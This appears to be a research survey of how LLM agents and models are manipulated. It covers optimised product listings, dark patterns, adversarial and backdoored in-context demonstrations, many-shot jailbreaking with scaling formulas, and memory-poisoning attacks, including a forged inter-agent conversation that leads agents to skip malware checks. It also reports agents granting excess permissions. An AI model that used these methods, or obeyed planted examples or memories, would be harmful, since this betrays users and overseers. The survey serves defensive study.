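One mouse pad's new title added the word "Large" and moved "Waterproof" closer to the front. This raised the pad's share of purchases by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, about 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last gain could have been chance. This was one of the most successful rewrites. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, and the average gain was 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the model.

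The same method works for the T-shirt. In this example, the numbers are invented.

| | Old listing | New listing |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent chose the shirt | 20 of 200 | 44 of 200 |
| Share of sessions | 10% | 22% |
| Odds (chosen ÷ not chosen) | 20 ÷ 180 = 0.111 | 44 ÷ 156 = 0.282 |

The new listing raised the shirt's share by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 (0.282 ÷ 0.111). This ratio is useful for comparing products with different starting shares, since the same increase in odds would raise a share of 1% to only 2.5%, but a share of 50% to 72%. At the price sensitivity that Allouah and colleagues estimated for GPT-4.1, the seller could charge about 78% more for the shirt with the new listing and still keep the original 10% share.

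### Text optimised to raise an item's rank

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, optimised text that contains no information for the shopper. They gave Llama-2, an open model, a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for affordable ones. They then used GCG, the gradient-based search for adversarial strings, to find text that would make the model's answer begin with their chosen product when added to that product's entry in the list.

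One test product was a $199 coffee machine that the model almost never recommended. After 100 rounds of search, it became the top recommendation. The model described it as relatively inexpensive, although the list included a $29 coffee maker.

The string worked less well when the researchers shuffled the list. Over 200 runs, it improved the machine's rank about 40% of the time, made no difference about 60% of the time, and very occasionally lowered the rank. For an $89 machine that usually came second, the string they found was about as likely to lower its rank as to raise it when the list was shuffled. Shuffling the products while searching for the strings made them much more reliable for both machines.

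Llama-2 is now an old model, and a perplexity filter should catch a string of random-looking tokens. The experiment also assumed that the shopping system had already retrieved the product's page. The rewritten mouse pad title is probably a better guide to what sellers will do, because it was readable and accurate and contained nothing for a filter to catch.

### Deceptive website designs

Besides writing the text of a listing, a website's owner decides which boxes start out ticked, which button stands out, and how many steps it takes to refuse an offer. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for deceptive designs that steer users towards the owner's goal, whatever the user intended.

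*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from real websites, each with one avoidable deceptive design. On the generated tasks, the designs worked on agents 60–79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. The results on real websites were similar. When the researchers removed the deceptive designs from the generated pages, the agents completed almost every task and never reached the unwanted outcome.

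The table shows how often each type of design worked on the generated tasks. The o3 agent was the most resistant overall.

| Type of design | People | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or preselected extras | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| False urgency | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Misleading wording or visual emphasis | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Claims of popularity | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| Obstacles to the user's choice | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
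| Unwanted steps presented as required | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The popularity results seem to conflict with those from Microsoft's market, where stronger models resisted invented reviews. The difference may come from the tasks. One task in *DECEPTICON* was to buy the "best" air fryer, and claims of popularity can influence a choice more when the request is that vague than when it lists required dishes.

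The designs succeeded more often against larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with the success rate rising from 38.5% at 3 billion parameters to 73.7% at 72 billion. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more had a similar effect. In the air fryer task, it closed an urgent pop-up at both levels of reasoning. It dismissed the pop-up as marketing when it reasoned little, but when it reasoned more, it later recalled the message as a possible sign of a worthwhile product and bought the product.

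Part of this trend may reflect how far agents get in their tasks. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested one small agent that fell for deceptive elements in 2% of tasks but completed only 6.5%. A more capable agent fell for them in 23.5% and completed 43.5%. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) also found that the agents best at completing tasks were the most susceptible, partly because they cleared obstacles quickly, even when that meant accepting the deceptive option.

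In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested agents without outright deception. The agents had to grant a website permission to use something, such as a file or the user's location. Only the presentation changed between tests, while the options and their consequences stayed the same. On a neutral page, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna granted no more access than the task needed in 88% of cases. This fell to 64% when the page highlighted a broader permission, 46% when the page preselected it, and 40% when the page did both.

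GPT-6-Luna completed the task every time, so a user who checked only the result would have noticed nothing wrong. Preselecting the narrowest permission raised its score to 100%, which suggests that it often just accepted the default. The effect was smaller on tasks that needed two permissions, where the combined cues lowered its score from 100% to 80%.

### Where marketing becomes an attack

All sellers try to influence buyers, so influence alone can't define an attack. Cuvin and colleagues reserve the term "dark pattern" for designs that intentionally deceive or manipulate. They distinguish these from advertising, where law and convention forbid deceptive tactics. But intent is hard to establish from a web page. Wang, Luo and colleagues avoid the question of intent by comparing the permissions an agent grants with those the task needs. They point out that routine design can have the same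 consequences as an attack, even with no identifiable attacker.

Some changes to the T-shirt listing are easy to classify. Invented reviews are deceptive whether a person or an agent reads them. Moving "100% cotton" to the start of the title is marketing, even if it increases sales to agents, because it gives the buyer relevant information. Adding a meaningless string that raises the shirt's rank is an attack, even if the rest of the listing is true, because the string gives the buyer no reason to want the shirt. Kumar and Lakkaraju call their method benign compared with data theft, but warn that it could distort competition.

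Cases that combine true facts with influence over the agent are harder to judge. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* tested general directions attached to a product. The facts about the product were true, the product met the user's core requirements, and the simulated user made the final choice. Wang and colleagues still treat the directions as an attack, arguing that a company's permission to publish content about its product doesn't give it authority to direct someone else's agent.

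That principle covers instructions but not a preselected box or a fast reply. A more useful test for those is whether the agent would have made the same choice with the options in a neutral order and no default. Researchers can check this with randomised experiments, without establishing anyone's intent. The results don't establish how large a difference should count as an attack, since even an honest shop has to put some product in the top row.

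### Do agents only inherit a human problem?

Misleading shops fooled people long before agents existed, so agents may add nothing new. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports that models are susceptible to the same framing and anchoring effects as people. Allouah and colleagues found that their agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. People did slightly worse than the o3 agent at avoiding hidden extras. If so, the main remedy would be consumer protection law, which already prohibits false advertising regardless of who reads it.

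The main reply is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misleading page fools 30% of human shoppers, a different 30% each time, while agents built on one model all fall for three pages in ten and never for the other seven. The average is the same, but a seller can test ten pages on a private copy of the agent and publish one that always works, which is impossible with human shoppers because the seller has no exact copies of them.

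The *ScamWorld* results suggest that different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Its scam sites deceived agents in 15–25% of runs, depending on the site's language. If each of the six models had an independent 25% chance of falling for each site, about 65 of the 363 sites would deceive none of them, and probably no site would deceive all six. In fact, 186 sites deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. Some of this overlap must come from the sites themselves, since a convincing fake shop would fool many people too.

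A manipulation that works in one case can fail in another. The mouse pad title that worked so well on GPT-4.1 had little effect on Gemini, and a user's stated preferences can outweigh a badge. A model update can also undo the effect of a seller's edits. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. A different office lamp also became the most popular in the mock shop, although no seller had edited a listing.

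## Adversarial demonstrations placed in a model's prompt

A shopping agent's prompt may include worked examples, such as past requests with the product that suited each one. An attacker who can edit those examples can influence the agent's choices without changing any product listing.

Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on language models that classify short texts, without tools or web pages. Because each input stays the same and has one correct answer, any loss of accuracy must come from the examples in the prompt.

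### What a model learns from examples

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative". These examples show the model the format of the answer, the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect, and the mapping from reviews to labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed these features one at a time to find out which matter.

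Correct labels mattered surprisingly little. Nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 percentage points when random labels replaced the correct ones. They usually lost more when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts (3 to 16 points) or when random English words replaced the labels (5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text). The models seemed to use the examples mainly to recognise a task they could already do.

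Reversed labels can mislead a model more than random ones, because random labels contradict each other and, in a two-label task, about half of them are right. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that small models mostly kept giving the true answers when every label was reversed. Large models followed the examples and scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, although GPT-3 fell only to guessing level. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that small models matched reversed labels about half the time, no better than chance. The ability to learn from examples can therefore also lead a model to learn false answers.

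Demonstrations can mislead a model even when their labels are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review examples. They rewrote some or all of them with a negation, so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.2% on ordinary reviews with the original examples, but only 66.0% when all 32 contained the negation. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts lowered the score much less. The researchers suggest that the model learned to reverse the apparent sentiment of a review, and did so even when the review contained no negation.

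The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Larger models were more resistant here but easier to mislead with reversed labels, possibly because they infer the mapping more exactly, which helps only when the mapping is true.

### How advICL edits the examples

In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced advICL, which makes small changes to the example texts. The labels, the instruction and the input to be classified stay the same. The attacker's objective is to

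choose δ₁, …, δ_N to minimise p(y_true | I, (x₁ + δ₁, y₁), …, (x_N + δ_N, y_N), x_test), with sim(xᵢ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ≥ 0.8 for every i

Here, I is the instruction, xᵢ and yᵢ are the text and label of example i, and δᵢ is the edit to that text. The untouched input is x_test, with correct label y_true. The function sim compares two texts by converting each into a vector with a separate model. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

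The algorithm first ranks the words in the examples by importance, measured by how much deleting each one changes the probability of the true answer. Starting with the most important word, it tries four kinds of edit: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters, or replacing the whole word. It keeps the edit that lowers the true answer's probability the most, as long as the example's similarity to the original stays above 0.8. It continues down the ranking until the model gives a wrong answer or the search reaches its limit.

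Applying the limit to each example separately makes the edits harder to notice. With a single limit for the whole prompt, the search can badly distort one example because the rest of the prompt keeps the overall similarity high. On film reviews, human annotators judged 88–90% of the successful advICL attacks to be coherent, grammatical and fluent, compared with 65–74% under a whole-prompt limit.

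In one published case, LLaMA-7B had to choose a topic for a passage about a former footballer. With unedited examples in its prompt, it chose "Athlete" with 89% probability. After a few small edits to the examples, including scrambling the letters of "River" in a passage about Romania, it chose "Artist" with 48% probability.

The passage came from DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia texts on 14 topics. With eight clean examples, LLaMA-7B classified 77.8% of its test passages correctly. After the attack, it classified 1.8% correctly. The attack success rate counts only the passages that the model got right to begin with:

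(77.8 − 1.8) ÷ 77.8 = 97.7%

In other words, out of 1,000 passages, the model would initially get 778 right, and the attack would change 760 of those answers. (Wang and colleagues report 97.72%, slightly more than the 97.69% these figures give, probably because they averaged over repeated runs.)

This is the success rate after a separate search for each passage, not the rate for a single edit. Few outsiders could carry out the attack. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the attacker must see the probabilities the model assigns to the labels, know the input and its correct answer in advance, and change the examples before the model processes that input.

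### Edits that work on unseen inputs

The same examples usually stay in a prompt while the inputs change, so an attacker would prefer edits that work on any input. Wang and colleagues developed a transferable version of advICL to find such edits. It takes 15 inputs that the model classifies correctly, shuffles them, and goes through them three times. For each input, it runs advICL on the current version of the examples. It keeps the new version only if the model then classifies fewer of the 15 inputs correctly and the text of the examples stays close to both the previous version and the original.

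The researchers then tested the finished examples on inputs they had not used in the search. With eight DBpedia examples, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy fell from 78.55% to 21.74%, a transfer success rate of 72.32%. Examples that ordinary advICL had edited for a single input had a transfer success rate of only 32.96% when reused on other inputs.

### Do more examples make a model easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of examples grows. Their main evidence is that advICL's success rate on DBpedia rose from 59.39% with one example to 97.72% with eight. The transferable version's results are less consistent. All results in the table are for LLaMA-7B.

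| Attack and task | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| advICL, encyclopedia topics | 59.39% | 91.33% | 97.72% |
| Transferable version, encyclopedia topics | 72.95% | 77.45% | 72.32% |
| Transferable version, film reviews | 15.47% | 32.77% | 40.95% |
| Transferable version, types of question | 21.67% | 40.69% | 50.08% |
| Transferable version, whether one sentence follows from another | 20.05% | 13.83% | 9.66% |

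On unseen inputs, extra examples helped the attacker in two tasks, made little difference in one and hindered the attacker in another. A simpler explanation for the advICL trend is that the attacker could edit every example, so a prompt with eight examples offered roughly eight times as much text to change. To separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more editable text, an experiment would have to fix the number of examples the attacker controls and then add clean ones.

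Qiu and colleagues' negation test comes closer to this, because it always used 32 examples and varied how many were edited. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 96.9% with 16 edited examples, 94.9% with 24 and 88.6% with 28. It dropped to 66.0% only when all 32 were edited. These edits weren't optimised to cause errors, so a deliberate attack might do more damage with fewer examples, but the result suggests that the share of tampered examples matters more than the total. Someone who contributes one example out of eight would probably succeed much less often than advICL's success rate implies.

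*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives a formula for jailbreak success that treats the number and the share of harmful examples as separate factors, along with the strength of the attack and the variety of harmful topics. When fitted to some combinations of these factors, the formula accurately predicted jailbreak success on others.

The position of the edited examples can also matter. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when the edited examples were in random positions and 58.1% when they were closest to the input. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with the edited examples closest to the input, so an attacker couldn't rely on one position for every model.

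### Learned suffixes, triggers and distorted representations

advICL makes the true answer less likely but doesn't control which wrong answer replaces it. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, wanted the model to give the same answer to every input. They added a few tokens to the end of each example and optimised them together, using gradients to shortlist replacements much as GCG does.

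The table shows how this affected Llama-3.1-8B with eight film-review examples when the attacker's chosen answer was always "positive".

| Examples in the prompt | Positive reviews labelled correctly | Negative reviews labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 97.4% | 81.0% |
| Edited in the style of advICL | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| With learned suffixes | 100% | 0.0% |

The suffixes made the model call every review positive. With only two examples they were much weaker, and the model still labelled 73.4% of negative reviews correctly. The advICL-style edits did not push the model towards "positive" at all, but they did cause more errors on positive reviews. The comparison therefore shows that these edits are poor at forcing a chosen answer, but it does not show that newer models are immune to them.

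The suffixes also worked when attached to other examples, including some from a second film-review dataset. However, finding them requires the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the model and supplies the examples in a system prompt that users can't see. Such an attacker has much more power than someone who submits an example to a shared collection.

A third design changes the model's behaviour only when a particular phrase appears. In ICLAttack, introduced by Zhao, Jia and colleagues in 2024, the attacker adds a trigger phrase to examples of one class and keeps their labels correct, so someone checking the labels would find no mistakes. If every positive review in the prompt contains the phrase, the model can learn to associate the phrase with "positive" and then mislabel a negative review that contains it.

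Zhou and colleagues point out that this attack works only if the trigger also appears in the later input. This seriously limits the attack when a user writes the input, but less so when the attacker does. For example, a seller who planted a phrase in a shopping agent's examples could include the same phrase in their own listing.

*ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns both the real task and the link between the trigger and the label from poisoned examples. In the paper's analysis, the attack's strength depends on how strongly the model favours one over the other. This would explain how a model given a poisoned prompt can still answer ordinary inputs well.

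ICLPoison, also from 2024, edits the examples so that the model's internal vectors differ as much as possible from those the clean examples would produce. The goal is to make the model worse at the task, not to steer it toward a particular label or purchase. The attacker doesn't need to know the later input or its answer, but has less control over the result.

### Examples that weaken refusals

Examples can also show a model what kind of behaviour to continue. Safety training teaches chat models to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers such requests, then add a new dangerous request at the end.

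Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, call this the In-Context Attack. They took 20 of the roughly 500 harmful requests in AdvBench and got answers to them by attacking a weaker model. The attacker can reuse these request-answer pairs for any new request, even on an unrelated subject, with no further search. The table gives the success rates against the 2023 version of GPT-4, including on a second benchmark, HarmBench.

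| Harmful examples in the prompt | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | 81% | 65% |

Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = λ × P_harmful + (1 − λ) × P_safe

Safety training makes λ small but not zero. Each harmful example is more probable under the harmful source than under the safe one, so it counts as evidence that the harmful source is producing the conversation. If each example is at least e^Δ times as probable under the harmful source, then after k examples the odds in its favour are at least

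λ ÷ (1 − λ) × e^(kΔ)

If λ is 1 in 10,000 and each example triples the odds, the harmful source has a probability of about 2% after five examples, 40% after eight and 86% after ten. This resembles the sudden rise between five and ten examples on AdvBench. If further safety training made λ a hundred times smaller, the attacker would need only four or five more examples to compensate.

This calculation assumes that earlier exchanges affect only the choice between the two sources, so it doesn't cover the case where a language model recognises a long run of harmful answers as an attack.

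Zhou and colleagues tried the same kind of examples on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which complied in 0.8% of cases with two examples and 1.5% with four. Adding learned suffixes raised these rates to 28.6% and 62.0%. But the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which could include useless replies. The low rates with two or four plain examples also don't show how the Llama model would respond to a longer prompt, since GPT-4 resisted five plain examples but not ten.

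### Many-shot jailbreaking

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to hundreds of examples, which had become possible once models could accept very long prompts. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests involving deception, discrimination and similar harms, while 256 worked consistently. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

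They found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer after n examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C × n^(−α) + K

C determines how hard the attack is with a single example, α determines how quickly further examples help, and K is the curve's lower limit. The next table uses invented values, with α = 0.5 and K = 0, and converts the results back into typical probabilities.

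| Examples | Probability if C = 8 | Probability if C = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% |

Doubling C makes a short attack far less likely to succeed, but an attacker can cancel the improvement by using four times as many examples. Anil and colleagues found that both supervised training and reinforcement learning for safety raised C but left α largely unchanged, even when the training data included many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. A lasting solution would have to reduce α or raise K, which caps the typical probability of success at e^(−K).

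This is difficult because learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of curve. If learning from harmful and harmless examples depends on the same mechanism, training that suppresses the first could damage the second. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α, so they picked up the harmful pattern from fewer examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

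The examples have to be varied, but they don't have to cover the subject of the final request. When Anil and colleagues asked for help with deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker can therefore ask for information they don't already have.

The curve has competing explanations. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose that the model updates its beliefs about which task it is doing, an idea similar to Wei and colleagues' mixture. Their formula fitted GPT-2 models as accurately as existing scaling laws. It also predicted when a behaviour that training had suppressed would return. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) argues instead that processing harmful examples is functionally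 equivalent to training the model on them. Under either explanation, safety training can leave the model capable of the unwanted behaviour, which examples can then bring back.

The basic attack also requires inserting false turns into the conversation. Anil and colleagues note that developers can do this through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model, but users of the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites can't. Replacing the usual speaker labels with "Question" and "Answer" didn't change how quickly the examples took effect, so filtering out fake speaker labels would not be enough to stop the attack.

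### Results on recent models

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, ran many-shot jailbreaking with 256 examples on newer models and also tested PANDAS, a refinement that selects its examples adaptively. The table gives the average success rate over 50 requests from AdvBench and 80 from HarmBench. These rates may include retries.

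| Model | Many-shot jailbreaking | PANDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% |

The attack still worked well on two of the five models and barely worked on the others. Capability doesn't explain the difference, since the older GPT-4o also scored 0% and the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 28%. Developers evidently have ways to stop the standard attack, but not all of them had applied one to these models.

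There is less evidence on attacks that change ordinary answers. Qiu and colleagues' tests include models from 2026, and the larger ones did well. On hard logic problems, adding distracting facts to all the examples and reordering their premises lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.9 percentage points, but Qwen3.5-27B's by only half a point. Unlike advICL, these tests used fixed edits and didn't search for the most harmful ones. The researchers cite BAM-ICL, a newer attack that manipulates examples within a set budget, but they didn't run it on their models. They tested only models with public weights, on text alone, and leave images and agents to future work.

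## How poisoned examples reach an agent

Attacks such as advICL assume the attacker can edit the examples in a model's prompt. In most products, the developer writes those examples and outsiders can't change them. But many agents also save what worked on one task and reuse it as an example when a similar task comes up, and an outsider can often influence what they save.

| Where the example comes from | What the agent reads | How an outsider can influence it |
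|---|---|---|
| Document collection | Passages similar to the current request | Edit a public page that the collection includes |
| Records of past tasks | Earlier requests and the steps taken | Use the agent as a customer, or supply a file it reads during a task |
| User memory | Facts about the user and their preferences | Supply a page, email or document that the user asks about |
| Skill files | Written procedures for repeated tasks | Publish a skill, or shape a task that the agent turns into one |
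| Conversation history | Earlier messages, or text that looks like them | Put an invented conversation in a message or file |

### A forged conversation between agents

Mo and colleagues imagine ULTRON working with three sub-agents that protect a computer network. One looks for intruders, one analyses suspicious files, and one oversees the system and decides when to involve the others. A malicious user uploads harmful files, describes them as software patches, and attaches "demonstrations" of how the agents should process them.

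The demonstrations are an invented conversation between the agents. In it, ULTRON declares the files safe, the overseer decides that no further checks are needed, and the file analyst agrees to stay out of it. When the real agents read this exchange, they may continue it and skip the malware check. In another version, the intrusion detector objects that the request comes from an unidentifiable address, and the overseer overrules it. A real agent that would normally raise this objection then sees that it has already been raised and overruled.

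The forged conversation contains a false claim that a trusted agent approved the files, and it also gives each agent an example of how to respond. Testing these two elements separately would show which one causes the harm, but Mo and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models tend to agree with claims in their prompts. Forged reasoning later succeeded against real agents, which makes the scenario more plausible, although those forgeries imitated a model's own thoughts rather than messages from other agents.

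### Writing, storage, retrieval and use

A forged conversation has to be in the context when the agents make their decision. Memory poisoning removes this requirement, but it adds other steps that can fail. The agent has to write the false record, the memory system has to keep it, a later request has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. The probability of success is therefore

P(written) × P(still stored | written) × P(retrieved | still stored) × P(used | retrieved)

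Suppose the T-shirt seller's page leads a shopping assistant to record that the user prefers the seller's brand. The table uses invented rates to compare two later requests.

| Stage | User asks for a T-shirt | User asks for train times |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 80% | 80% |
| Still stored | 90% | 90% |
| Retrieved | 95% | 10% |
| Used | 50% | 5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 0.36% |

Halving any one of these rates halves the total, so a defender can work on whichever stage is easiest to control. A high rate at one stage is weak evidence of a dangerous attack, because the rates at other stages may be low. This matters when comparing papers, because some use "attack success rate" for the share of false records written and others for the share of harmful actions taken.

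### A trigger that retrieves the attacker's records

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) focused on retrieval in *AgentPoison*. The agents they attacked store each past task as a request paired with its solution. An encoder converts each new request into a vector. The agent then retrieves the records whose requests have the most similar vectors and uses those records as demonstrations in its prompt.

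The attacker adds a few records with harmful solutions, such as a sudden stop for an agent that drives a car. If their requests looked like ordinary ones, they would compete with all the honest records. The attacker therefore adds a short trigger phrase to each poisoned request. An automated search chooses the phrase so that any request containing it ends up far from the honest records and close to the poisoned ones. The search tries to

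minimise L_uni + λ × L_cpt, with L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh

L_uni is the negative of the average distance between requests with the trigger and the centres of the clusters of benign requests, so it falls as the triggered requests move away from the benign ones. L_cpt is the average distance between the triggered requests and their mean, so it falls as they move closer together. The number λ sets the balance between these two goals. The limit on L_tar requires the poisoned records to make the harmful action likely, and the limit on L_coh keeps the text readable.

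In an invented example, a driving request might have a similarity of 0.90 to the closest clean record and 0.30 to the closest poisoned one. Adding the trigger might change these to 0.40 and 0.95, so the agent would retrieve poisoned records into its prompt. Without the trigger, the agent retrieves clean records and works normally, which makes the tampering hard to notice.

Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, answering questions and searching health records. When requests contained the trigger, the agents retrieved poisoned records 82% of the time, and the attacker achieved the intended result 63% of the time. If every success depended on a poisoned record, about 77% of those retrievals led to that result (63 ÷ 82). Fewer than one record in 1,000 was poisoned, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which is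 close to the retrieval rate but well above the 63% end-to-end success rate.

The search for triggers uses the encoder's weights, although the triggers also transferred to other encoders, including a closed one from OpenAI. The attack's other requirements are harder to meet. The attacker must be able to add records to the store, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages that the agent searches. The trigger must also appear in the later request, as with ICLAttack, so the attacker has to submit that request or insert the phrase into text that a user passes on.

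### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that avoids both requirements. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users all share one memory. After each task, the agent uses the user's feedback to decide whether to save the request and its own reasoning, so attackers can approve their own harmful records.

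Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B's number. The agent repeats this claim as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B's data, and saves the exchange. Dong and colleagues call the repeated claim a bridging step because it connects a question about A to an answer about B.

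The saved request still contains the strange note, which makes it less similar to a real user's question and therefore less likely to be retrieved. So the attacker asks again with the end of the note removed, then with even less of it. Each time, the agent retrieves the earlier poisoned records and copies their bridging step, so it needs less prompting. The final record contains a normal question followed by false reasoning. When someone else asks about patient A, the agent retrieves that record and copies its reasoning.

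Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, all based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to write a malicious record succeeded, and the attack produced the intended false reasoning in 76.8% of cases. The attack depends on users sharing a memory, because if each user had a separate one, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account first.

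### False successes in a README file

An attacker without an account can plant records in an agent's memory through a document. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested this on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. They gave it a README-style file with code that built a memory containing 110 records of supposedly successful tasks. Of these, 100 described ordinary work and 10 recommended dangerous shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. The researchers tagged the dangerous records as "validated" and "safe".

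The agent searched this memory in two ways, by shared words and by vector similarity. It took the top three records from each search, so a poisoned record had to rank highly in only one of them. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, about five times their 9.1% share of the memory.

Srivastava and He conclude that the agent's behaviour drifted towards the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval, and they wrote the 12 requests themselves. The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in an untrusted document. An attacker who can make the agent run such code could often cause harm more directly, though poisoned records would last beyond the session.

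### False memories about the user

Many assistants also save facts about each user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document that the user asks the assistant to read, but has no access to the memory or to later conversations. The document leads the assistant to save a false memory, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. This memory may do no harm until the user exports a file.

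An automated search produced a reusable text wrapper that could carry any false memory the attacker chose. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. They then tested whether 400 of those memories influenced the assistant in new sessions without the document. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory. The table gives the results for related requests when the memory was meant to change an agent's actions.

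| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed most in what they agreed to write to memory. When the user's request was unrelated to a false memory, agents retrieved the memory only 13–18% of the time, and used it in only 6–17% of the cases where they had retrieved it. A false memory about file exports is therefore a threat mainly when the user exports files, which is also when the attacker wants it to work.

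Multiplying the three rates gives about 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.4. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the stages, the end-to-end rates for related requests ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, so the estimate for GPT-5.4 is too high, probably because they tested later use on the same memories for every model, whether or not that model had agreed to write them. Memories meant to change an assistant's opinions or recommendations were easier to plant, and their end-to-end rates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%.

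These write rates depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers formatted its documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. On the live websites, 24 of 25 attacks wrote the false memory in ChatGPT, and 24 of 25 did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in their tests, so these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

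The retrieval rates come from a system in which a separate model selects the relevant memories. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT instead places every saved memory in the context. In that design, a false memory reaches the model in every conversation, even when it is unrelated to the topic.

### The same attack on five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied how much the memory system matters. They joined tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences, with each task in its own session. They added an instruction to one tool result in the first task, then let the agent keep working and updating its memory. The instruction might present forwarding invoices to an outside address as the user's preference.

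The next table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one environment. An automated search had refined the instruction separately for each memory system.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed once retrieved | Followed in later tasks | Sequences with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
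| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

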